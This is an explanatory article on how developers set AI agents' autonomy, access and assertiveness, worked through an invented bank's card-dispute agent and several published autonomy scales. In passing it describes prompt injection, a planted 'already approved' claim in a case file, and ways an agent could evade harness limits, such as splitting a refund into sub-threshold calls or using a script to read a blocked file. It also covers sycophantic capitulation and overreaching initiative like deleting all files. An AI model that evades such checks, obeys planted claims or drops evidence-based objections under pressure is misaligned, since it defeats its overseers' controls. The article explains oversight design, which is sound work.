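# Setting how far AI agents act on their own, from prototypes to banks

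## What is being set when an agent's autonomy is set?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent can search a company's files, run a program, read the result, correct a mistake and continue until the job is done. Along the way, it may delete a file, send an email or pay a bill. An agent's autonomy is how much of this it may do without a person deciding or approving. The people who build and deploy the agent choose that amount, so the same model can be used in one product that asks before every step and in another that runs overnight unsupervised.

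The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that researchers have used it in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The confusion also affects users. They cite work by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent a task at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

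### One pass round the loop

Take an invented bank that uses an agent for disputed card payments. A cardholder finds a charge she does not recognise and writes to the bank. The agent reads the case, drafts a reply and can refund the money, and a clerk in the disputes team works alongside it. Around the model sits the harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, runs the actions it requests and applies the limits. (Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) has the phrase "software scaffolding around a model".)

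Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same cycle for agents built on Claude. For a dispute over a $38 parking charge it would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the bank's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the clerk's request to deal with the case.
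2. The model processes the prompt and produces output. If the output is only a message to the clerk, the loop ends there. Otherwise it contains a tool call, which is a request, in a fixed format, for one action. In this case the model requests the case file.
3. The harness checks the tool call against its rules. The rules permit reading, so the harness fetches the file.
4. The harness adds the contents of the file to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text.
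5. This time the output is a request to refund $38. The harness checks that too, and what happens next depends on the rules the bank has chosen.

The model has not touched the payment system. It produced a line of text with a sum in it, and the harness either acts on that line or doesn't. Anthropic tells developers that the model picks the tool call and the developer controls whether it runs. When a call is refused, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and Anthropic's toolkit doesn't limit how many times this cycle repeats unless the developer adds a limit.

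Suppose the bank tries three settings for step 5. Under the draft-only setting, the agent reads the case and writes a reply, and the clerk makes any refund by hand. Under the approval setting, the agent can request a refund, but the harness holds each request until the clerk allows or refuses it through an approval prompt. Under the threshold setting, the harness pays refunds of up to $50 at once and sends anything larger to the clerk. The $50 limit is an escalation trigger, a condition that makes the agent stop and ask a person. The parking charge would wait for the clerk under the first two settings, but under the third the cardholder would have her money before anyone at the bank had looked at the case.

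### Capability, access, autonomy and assertiveness

The model can be identical in all three versions, reading the merchant's evidence equally well and being equally likely to pick the right outcome. This capability is separate from what the bank lets the model do on its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their whole scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on this separation. They treat autonomy as "a deliberate design decision" and point out that an agent with excellent test scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A fairly weak agent can also run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

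The bank could also change only the agent's capability, by running a stronger model under the same rules. The rules may then no longer fit. Anthropic observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Anthropic has in mind restrictions that developers could now remove, but other restrictions could become inadequate, because a stronger model may find a way around a limit that the earlier model could not.

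Access is the data, tools and credentials that an agent can reach. It is the thing people most often confuse with autonomy, perhaps because both sound like "what the agent is allowed to do". Lecture slides from UT Austin separate them with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and note that Codex has a different setting for each. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which can run continuously in the background without supervision, so it has high autonomy and very little access. Another agent might have dozens of tools and stop constantly for feedback.

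For the card-dispute agent, the distinction matters most under the draft-only setting, because the bank can build that setting in two ways. It can leave out the refund tool, so that no output from the model could move money, or it can connect the tool and tell the model not to use it. The clerk would normally see no difference, but if the model misreads a case or somebody tricks it, only the agent with the connected tool could issue a refund. Access can also exceed need in subtler ways. If the authorised scope of the task (the actions the bank has permitted for it) is one cardholder's complaint, a credential that works for every card account in the bank reaches far beyond that scope.

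Another part of autonomy is assertiveness, which is how readily an agent takes the initiative when instructions are unclear and how firmly it objects when it disagrees. Suppose a cardholder writes about a $38 charge, "I don't know this charge, though my son sometimes uses the card," and the threshold setting permits a refund. Two models with the same tools and permissions might respond differently. One might refund the charge and close the case, while the other might ask the clerk whether the bank counts a family member's purchase as unauthorised. If the clerk orders a refund that the evidence plainly contradicts, one model might comply silently and the other might object first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives a more extreme example in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files.

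Some evidence suggests that an agent's tendency to stop and check in varies independently of any rule about asking. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often. Anthropic takes this as a sign of its training's effect. The figures do not isolate training from other causes, such as harder tasks containing more gaps, but they show an agent stopping more or less often for reasons that come from the task and the model.

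In principle, each of the four can change independently, but changing the model tends to change two at once, because the training that makes a model more capable also shapes its habits. A bank that upgrades its model to read evidence better may also get an agent that is more inclined to act on its own, even if its permissions stay the same.

### Where a setting can live

The $50 threshold might be a habit the model learned in training, a sentence in its instructions, or a check in the harness, backed by the credentials the harness holds. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, similarly divide the design of agents into weights (the numbers inside a model, which training fixes), context (the text available to the model as it runs) and harness. They argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model rather than to it. They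 are writing about how well agents perform rather than how well limits hold, but their view still implies that a bank can change an agent's behaviour a good deal without any say over its training.

Training is poorly suited to setting a figure like $50, which the bank may want to change next month, but it can give a model a general disposition. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. OpenAI trains its models towards the *Model Spec*, whose guidance on side effects favours reversible steps and actions in proportion to the goal. Neither company claims that the result is dependable in every case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the written policy and can teach the wrong thing by accident. Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model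 may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations. A model that departs from a disposition is perhaps not "disregarding" it, because a disposition is not an order, but the bank still cannot count on the disposition to hold in a particular case that matters.

Instructions such as "Do not refund more than $50 without approval" are easy to add to a prompt and easy to change. Codex relies partly on instructions like this. As Bolin describes, it inserts a message telling the model which folders it can write to and when to ask the user's permission to run a command, and it adds a new message if the user changes the approval setting partway through. A model will usually follow such instructions, but it may not if it loses track in a long case, reads them too loosely, or encounters a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent has to process.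 An instruction can influence the model's next output but cannot block an output that ignores it.

The harness is different because its check runs after the model has produced its output and before that output takes effect. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, says that rules of this kind are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions shape only what Claude tries to do. If the harness refuses every refund above $50 that lacks a clerk's approval, it will refuse an unapproved request for $900, however good the model's reasons look. The bank can also add a hard limit that neither the agent nor an ordinary approval can lift, such as a $500 ceiling on refunds. If the harness holds no credential for the payment system, it cannot issue refunds at all.

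The same sentence can serve as an instruction to the model or as a check on it, so the two are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's account of agents, the harness includes both instructions and guardrails, and it tells Claude never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. The model will probably follow that rule if it is a line in the prompt, but cannot skip it if it is written into the code that submits the claim. If a supplier told a bank that its agent "always asks before refunding", the bank would want to know whether that rule is in the prompt or in the code.

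An agent cannot disregard a check that the harness enforces, but the check covers only the routes its designers thought of. A rule in Claude Code that forbids reading a file blocks the built-in file tools and the common commands for displaying files, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic directs users to operating system restrictions to block such scripts. Codex's isolation applies to its own command tool, and tools from other suppliers must supply their own guardrails. An agent could also get past the bank's threshold if the harness checks each call separately, since four refunds of $45 on a $180 dispute would each pass.

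### Who may change a setting

The company that develops the model controls its training. The deploying organisation, here the bank, writes the standing instructions and configures the harness, or pays a supplier to do so. The user, here the clerk, makes requests and answers approval prompts. In the *Model Spec*, "developer" means the customer who builds on OpenAI's models, here the bank or its supplier, not OpenAI.

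When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants its models to follow a fixed order of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last, as defaults that even a hint from context can override. If the bank's prompt requires approval for refunds above $50 and a clerk types "just refund it" for a larger one, the model should follow the bank's rule. But models learn this order through training, and OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the document that sets it out.

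Software can impose a similar ranking more firmly. Claude Code lets an organisation distribute managed settings that its staff cannot override, and University of Vermont guidance tells staff that they cannot re-allow an action these settings refuse. Within those limits, users keep some choice. In Anthropic's consumer apps, they can mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. In Claude Code, they can switch the permission mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as setting what Claude may do without asking first. The bank might let a clerk move the dispute agent from the threshold setting down to the approval setting when something looks odd, but let only a manager move it up.

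In this arrangement, the cardholder can't change anything. Her letter reaches the model in the case file, as the result of a tool call, and OpenAI gives tool results no authority unless someone with higher authority has delegated some to them. The model should therefore treat a line such as "the bank has already approved this refund" as a claim to check. If the bank put the same agent behind a chat window on its website, she would become the user, and the model would treat what she typed as instructions.

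## How are levels of agent autonomy defined?

The bank's names for its three settings (draft-only, approval and threshold) would mean nothing to a supplier or a regulator. Researchers have proposed numbered scales of autonomy so that people in different organisations can compare such settings. Most of the recent scales have five levels, but they measure different things, so the same agent can be at level 4 on one and level 5 on another.

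### Scales for earlier machines

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of undersea vehicles. Their influential scale has ten levels of automation, ranging from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it. The levels in between depend on who makes the final decision. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries the action out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person what it did, and at level 8 it tells the person only if asked.

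A single number of this kind fits only a machine that is equally automatic in everything it does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting, and sets a separate level for each. The card-dispute agent gathers and analyses information with little help under all three of the bank's settings, which differ mostly in the level for acting.

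Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose levels first by their effects on people, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions. But it is doubtful that a level predicts those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with another researcher that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level can still describe what a designer has set up, but a bank could not infer from "level 5" how carefully its clerks will read what they approve.

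### The user's role

Feng and colleagues define each level by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Each level also has controls that the developer must supply.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a report that the user has open. The agent needs an invocation or an approval before it acts, and it leaves matters of preference to the user.
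- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the work between them. The user can edit the agent's plan and output freely. The developer must provide a way for either to hand control to the other, and a shared view of progress.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over. Here the agent needs a way to collect detailed feedback as well as a yes or no.
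- **Level 4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or reaches a consequential action. The developer must provide approval prompts for consequential actions and let the user specify in advance which conditions require one.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but can't give it any input.

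Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse, since the agent does most of the work in both. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent would choose a format itself and ask the user only to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, while level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think level 5 may be justified in closed environments, or where a user's intervention would make the result worse. The "user" in their levels may be another AI agent. An agent whose approver is a second model would therefore count as level 4 even if no person ever saw its requests, so a bank that assumes the approver is human could be badly misled.

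They claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, but this seems to conflict with the test they propose for verifying an agent's level and issuing autonomy certificates. The tester lets the agent work alone, then adds human help until it does well enough, and the least help it needs determines its level. A stronger model could therefore score a higher level even if its developer had not changed any permissions. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could manage, which is closer to capability than to the developer's choice.

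### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do. They work at ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure that the company's risk reviewers could follow. They compare agents to human staff, who may be fully able to do a job and still need a manager's approval for it.

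The permission scale has five Allowed Autonomy Levels. At A1 ("hands on"), a person calls the agent for one limited task and corrects any mistake directly. At A2 ("instructions on"), the agent only advises, and people take every action. At A3 ("eyes on"), the agent does multi-step work under supervision, and each action must be approved by a person, be reversible, or have some way to limit the harm. At A4 ("mind on"), people set the goal and constraints beforehand but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 ("mind off"), people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

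The capability scale runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. On this scale, C3 is like a junior operator and C4 is like a senior one. Reviewers assess capability first because it caps the permission level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they lower the permission level until it is. An application that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

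ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below their caps. The first finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in live drilling readings. Reviewers rated it C4 because it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job to reach a single goal. The company runs it at A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt data in other systems. The second answers questions for engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is at C3, but the company lets it only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

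Zheng and colleagues believe these cases show that the framework manages risk effectively. I think the cases show only that reviewers can use it to reach a decision and explain it. To show that A3 was the right level for the data system, Zheng and colleagues would need to compare errors at different levels, which they do not do.

### How much of the work, and how much effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. Their version grades an AI system by how much of the work it can do without its principal, the person or group directing it. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates, and at A.1 it can do a single task by itself. At A.2 it does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal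 for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances and the principal oversees it in others, and at A.5 it needs no oversight in any circumstances. They regard A.5 as undesirable unless the system is well aligned, limited in capability and wholly contained in its effects.

"Efficacy" is a separate score, from E.0 to E.5, for an agent's effects. It combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it works in, which may be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. An agent with limited powers scores E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. One example contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions.

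Software that moves money fits this scheme poorly. When the harness pays a $38 refund under the threshold setting, the payment doesn't go through a person, so the environment is not mediated, but the agent doesn't handle physical objects either. E.3 seems the closest fit, because a payment, like a physical action, has lasting effects that nobody can simply reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores only as rough guidance.

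### Autonomy and agency as two axes

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also use a second axis, and theirs accommodates payments more easily. They write for regulated organisations, with examples from the public sector. Their autonomy levels come from Feng and colleagues, with a change at the top that matters below. The other axis is agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect. Agency is close to what access means here, but its upper levels depend on how hard an action is to undo:

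1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can write things that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions, updates to official records and payments.

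A clerk's approval does not lower the agency level, since a payment is just as hard to reverse after someone has approved it.

Some positions on these two axes work better than others. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to catch errors, so Safin and Balta argue that the agent's reach must shrink to what the model can handle alone. They consider an agent workable if it can change official records but a person triggers each step, or if it works unattended but only reads, such as a monitor that scans new legislation and posts briefings. An agent that files contracts and updates official records without anyone approving individual steps has the most potential benefit but is the hardest to justify. At the other extreme, an agent that only summarises text somebody pastes in brings little benefit.

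Safin and Balta draw curves through positions that they consider equally viable. The curves are a sketch, not based on measurements, but the reasoning seems sound to me. It also qualifies the claim that autonomy and capability are separate, because they expect some combinations to become workable with a stronger model.

They describe six tactics for moving an agent along the axes, three for autonomy and three for agency. The bank could use them as follows:

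| Tactic | What it does | In the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Pauses at a fixed step every time | Every refund waits for the clerk |
| Escalation | Lets the agent stop when it judges that it should | The agent passes on a case with contradictory evidence |
| Multi-agent delegation | Gives part of the work to another agent, which raises autonomy | A second agent, in place of the clerk, checks the merchant's evidence |
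| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes a tool | The bank connects or removes the refund tool |
| Tool fencing | Restricts what a tool will accept | The refund tool accepts only the account in the case |
| Write staging | Puts a draft stage before the final change | The agent creates a pending refund and the clerk commits it |

The $50 threshold doesn't quite match either of the first two. It isn't a checkpoint in their sense because small refunds go through without a pause, and it isn't their kind of escalation because the harness applies the rule regardless of how the agent judges the case.

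Write staging and ordinary approval may look the same to a clerk, who in both cases reviews a proposed refund and clicks to allow it. With ordinary approval, the agent has a tool that can make the payment, and the harness holds the request. Write staging lets the agent create only a pending record, which lowers its agency from level 5 to level 4.

Deciding which actions are easy to undo takes judgement. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. In an early design, an expert reviewed each item before the agent sent it. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers changed this so that the agent refers only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta rate sending the emails as agency level 4 because the recipients can correct a mistake. That seems generous, because a recipient can forward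 a misdirected letter to the right department but will already have seen any confidential information in it.

### The card-dispute agent on each scale

Other scales use similar words for different things. Lassiter and Bent compare several, including one by Morris and colleagues (2023) that describes the AI's role as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. At level 2 of that scale, the AI is the consultant and does substantial work only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. Lassiter and Bent also include a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in which the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement.

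The table shows where the bank's three settings fall on all of these scales, assuming that the draft-only agent has no refund tool and saves its draft in the case file. Some placements are debatable because nobody designed these scales for card disputes.

| Scale | Draft-only | Approval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 4 | 5 | 7 or 8 up to $50, 5 above |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, level for acting | Low | Medium | High up to $50, medium above |
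| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission, A1–A5 | A2 | A3 | A3 if the clerk supervises and the bank can reverse small refunds, otherwise A4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy, A.0–A.5 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy, E.0–E.5 | E.2 | E.2 | About E.3 up to $50, E.2 above |
| Safin and Balta, autonomy, 1–5 | 2 | 4 | 5 up to $50, 4 above |
| Safin and Balta, agency, 1–5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
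| Morris and colleagues, 1–5 | 2 | 4 | 5 up to $50, 4 above |
| OECD, four levels | Only recommends | Acts if a person approves | No human involvement up to $50, approval above |

For the bank, the most important difference between the approval and threshold settings is whether money can leave before anyone has looked at the case. Feng and colleagues' scale puts both settings at level 4, because an approver at that level may specify in advance which actions need approval, such as refunds above $50. Most of the other scales separate the two.

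Level 5 also means different things in scales that share a source. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user can only switch the agent off, so an agent that refers large refunds to a clerk cannot be at level 5. In Safin and Balta's version, the user is an observer who can intervene, and an agent that refers only doubtful cases to a person is at level 5 for the routine ones. By that definition, the refund agent would be at level 5 for small refunds.

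The schemes also differ on reversibility. Suppose the bank adds a one-day delay during which it can cancel any small refund. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the agent might then be at A3 instead of A4, since reversible actions can qualify for the lower level. Under Safin and Balta's scheme, the agent's autonomy level would stay the same and its agency level would fall.

An agent with a low level of autonomy can still carry a high risk. If a clerk tells an agent to refund $5,000 and the agent does exactly that, it fits A1 on Zheng and colleagues' scale. An agent that only drafts advice is a level higher, at A2, but the refund agent can lose the bank far more money through a mistyped account number. A supplier's statement that its product is "a level 4 agent" is therefore close to useless unless the supplier also names the scale and lists the actions the product can take.

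### One level for the agent or one for each action?

Several entries in the threshold column have two values because the bank treats small and large refunds differently. Critics of single levels can extend this point to the different actions within one dispute. The agent may read a file without needing permission, draft a letter that a clerk reviews, pay a refund that needs approval only above $50, and close the case. Calling the whole arrangement "level 4" hides the differences a risk manager would most want to see.

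I think the objection is right about giving a whole system a single level, but the scales are still usable because a designer can assign a level to each action. Parasuraman and his co-authors had already taken a step toward this by separating deciding from acting. Safin and Balta do it explicitly in an example about matching applicants to public funding. One stage of the system writes eligibility rules into a database without anyone approving each rule, so it has autonomy level 5. At a later stage, the applicant must check a profile before the search begins, so that step has level 4. ExxonMobil's data system can likewise look for gaps by itself while a person approves consequential repairs.

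Assigning levels this way requires someone to sort the actions, which can be difficult. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval as an open question. The bank can avoid part of the problem by sorting actions in advance by type and amount, which the harness can check without relying on the model's judgement. Replies to cardholders are harder to sort, because a letter may only acknowledge a complaint or may admit that the bank was at fault.

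Setting a level for each action separately can also miss the effect of combining actions. Each component of ExxonMobil's data system has capability C3, but reviewers rated the whole system C4 because the components together can pursue a goal that none could reach alone. Similarly, reading a case file and sending an email may each be safe enough to run without approval, but an agent that can do both can send a cardholder's records to the wrong person. The bank would have to set levels for such combinations as well as for each action.

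## How is an agent made more or less assertive?

An agent's assertiveness has two parts, initiative and firmness. They need to be adjusted separately because an agent can boldly start work on an unclear request and still give in as soon as a clerk disagrees with it.

### Telling an agent to act or to wait

The wording of a request alone affects how assertive an agent is. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude makes changes when directly told to, but a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if the user wanted Claude to make the changes.

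A developer can also use the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types, to set a default for every request. Anthropic supplies two samples with opposite defaults. Under the first, Claude should make changes rather than suggest them. When the user's intent is unclear, it should infer the most useful likely action, look up missing details with its tools and go ahead. Under the second, Claude should make no changes until clearly asked, and should answer ambiguous requests with information and recommendations.

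OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls this property "agentic eagerness". The company's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* contains one of its boldest sample instructions, which tells the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and write it down afterwards, without asking the human to confirm it, "as you can always adjust later". That is sensible for code, since a programmer can review an edit and undo it, but it is a poor instruction for an agent that sends money or letters, which the bank may not be able to get back.

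OpenAI's newer samples still push the model towards action but attach conditions. *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model to stop to clarify only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Otherwise it should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. A bank that copied this sample would still have to say whether a refund counts as irreversible. The model could reasonably take either view, since a bank can only sometimes recover a mistaken refund.

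Developers can choose opposite readings of the same phrase. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests telling the model to treat "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them. The reviewer's rules treat "can we fix this?" as a question. If a clerk typed "Can we refund this one?", an agent following OpenAI's sample might request the refund, while a reviewer following Anthropic's rule would treat the refund as unauthorised.

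Developers can also increase an agent's initiative by telling the model that nobody is available. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends this for a model that sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The suggested instruction begins by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. Anthropic attributes much of the effect to this opening, and warns that the instruction can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. It suits an agent that runs overnight. The card-dispute agent works alongside a clerk, so the statement would be false and would discourage questions that the clerk could easily answer.

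Developers can use more than the system prompt to adjust an agent's assertiveness, but they may not control everything else the model reads. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it can open, and OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in those files can make it stop early. An old procedure document with the line "confirm all changes with the customer" might halt the disputes agent on every case. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that made it pause.

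Few measurements of these samples' effects have been published. OpenAI tells developers to evaluate its prompts on their own work and doesn't report how often agents ask questions with and without them. Anthropic does report a result for an instruction that restrains Claude Fable 5.1. When asked to build a feature, this model sometimes also fixes nearby code or extends behaviour that nobody mentioned. The instruction is to report such things at the end instead, and to build only for the most direct reading of an ambiguous task. Unrequested additions dropped substantially, with no measurable change in task success. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the drop or describe the tasks, but the result suggests that developers can remove some kinds of initiative with little effect on task success. The result concerns extra work, though, so it is weaker evidence on whether an agent should stop and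 ask before doing the work it was given.

### One case under two instructions

Suppose a cardholder writes, "Please sort out the gym payments on my card." Her file contains three monthly payments of $45 and an email in which she cancelled her membership after the first. She may want the last two payments back, or all three, or she may only want the bank to stop future ones. The agent is on the threshold setting, so the harness pays refunds of up to $50 at once. The bank is considering two versions of one instruction:

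- **Cautious:** "If it is unclear what the cardholder wants, do not make a refund. Report what you found and ask the clerk."
- **Bold:** "If it is unclear what the cardholder wants, assume the most likely meaning, finish the case and note your assumption."

With the cautious version, the agent reads the file, finds the email and tells the clerk that two payments came after the cancellation. It asks whether to refund them, then stops without moving any money. If the clerk has forty other cases open, the cardholder waits, and the gym may take a fourth payment in the meantime.

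The bold version of the agent reads the same file and assumes that the cardholder wants the two later payments back. It requests two refunds of $45, and the harness pays both because each is under the limit. The agent then writes to her, notes its assumption in the file and closes the case. If it guessed correctly, she has her money within minutes. But she may have rejoined the gym and been complaining about the price. In that case, the bank has paid her $90 it didn't owe, and the note explains the error without recovering the money.

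A third version could avoid much of the delay. OpenAI recommends that the model do all the authorised work first, so that the user's approval is the final step and applies to something concrete. The disputes agent would draft the letter, prepare both refunds without paying them, and ask the clerk one question about the finished proposal. If the developer adds a tool for it, GPT-6.2 can also ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could then check the gym's cancellation terms while waiting for the clerk to reply.

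This version depends on the agent being able to prepare a refund without paying it, and on what the model takes the cardholder's request to authorise. Under the same OpenAI sample, the model doesn't need permission for anything the task instruction strongly implies, and it could read "sort out the gym payments" as implying a refund. For the agent to ask every time, the bank would have to state that a request to look into a payment doesn't authorise a refund.

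### Budgets, stopping conditions and reasoning effort

A developer can state how much work the agent should do before it answers or asks, rather than describe a general attitude. OpenAI suggests setting a limit on the number of tool calls, called a tool budget, and stating when the agent should check in with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* limits searching in a similar way. The model starts with one broad search and searches again only for specific reasons, such as a missing date or a document it has to read. After each result, it checks whether it has enough evidence to answer the main request and, if so, answers.

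One of the samples in that guide would suit the disputes team quite well. The agent has to resolve a customer's issue from the available policy and account data and complete any permitted action before replying. If evidence is missing, it should ask for "the smallest missing field". In the gym case, the agent would ask which payments the cardholder wants back instead of sending her a form about her whole complaint.

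The bank could also have the harness limit the number of tool calls. This is cruder than a budget in the prompt, because the limit applies regardless of where the agent is in the task. If the agent reaches it after issuing a refund but before sending the letter that explains it, the cardholder receives money without knowing why.

OpenAI advises developers to save words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. For matters of judgement, including when to ask, it prefers a decision rule, such as asking only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt contains "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Older models needed that emphasis. A bank that wrote "ALWAYS ask the clerk if unsure" might likewise get a question about every case, although Anthropic's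 warning is about tools, not questions.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Higher effort can help GPT-6.2 persist through its final checks on a long task. Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start, especially at higher effort, and Anthropic suggests a lower setting if the model is still too aggressive after changes to the prompt. Lower effort doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious, though. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 is less likely to search and more likely to answer from memory. A disputes agent that never looked for the cancellation email would ask fewer questions only because it had missed the problem. The same level name, such as "medium", may also mean a different amount of thinking on a new model than on the old one.

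### Holding to an objection

Now suppose a clerk orders a refund for a cardholder who says her parcel never arrived, and the agent objects because the merchant has supplied a signed delivery receipt. The clerk replies, "No, you're wrong, she never got it." The clerk may have spoken to the cardholder and learned that the signature isn't hers, or may just want to close the case. The agent should change its view in response to new evidence, but not to disagreement alone. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic agent in the disputes team would abandon its reading of the evidence whenever a clerk was impatient.

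Another of the samples for Claude Fable 5.1 separates keeping an opinion from refusing an order. If the model sees a real problem with a task, it should say so in a sentence or two and continue under stated assumptions. If the user has heard the concern and repeats the request, the decision is the user's, and the model should deliver everything that was asked. Under that instruction, the disputes agent would point to the receipt once and then request the refund, without having to pretend that the clerk had persuaded it.

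Anthropic recommends much more resistance for agents that handle payments or financial records. Under its sample text for these agents, Claude must not release a payment even if a person says they have checked and approved it. Claude may say that a check took place only if an earlier tool result in the session showed it. Otherwise, it must name the person who said so. In a report that others will rely on, Claude must keep the figures that the documents support as the main version, even if a user who wants different figures says they know the documents differ. Claude can put the user's figures in a separate, labelled what-if.

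The two samples can work together, because a clerk may have the authority to decide on a refund but can't change what the evidence shows. The agent could follow the clerk's decision and still write "the clerk reports that the parcel did not arrive" alongside the merchant's receipt. It shouldn't write "parcel not delivered", because it hasn't confirmed this and an auditor who reads the file later will have only the record.

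Some instructions about an agent's manner may accidentally make it less firm. One sample personality in the GPT-5.5 guide has the model assume that the user is competent and, when the user points out an error, acknowledge it plainly and fix it, which works if there was an error. A sample for GPT-6 tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps because of hypothetical risk, and a model might therefore withhold an objection that the clerk needed to hear. OpenAI presents both as ways to make the model pleasant and efficient to work with, and doesn't report their effect on disagreement. To measure that effect, a tester would have clerks push back both when the agent is right and when it is wrong, because counting only how often the agent holds its position would reward stubbornness.

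### When initiative exceeds what the user authorised

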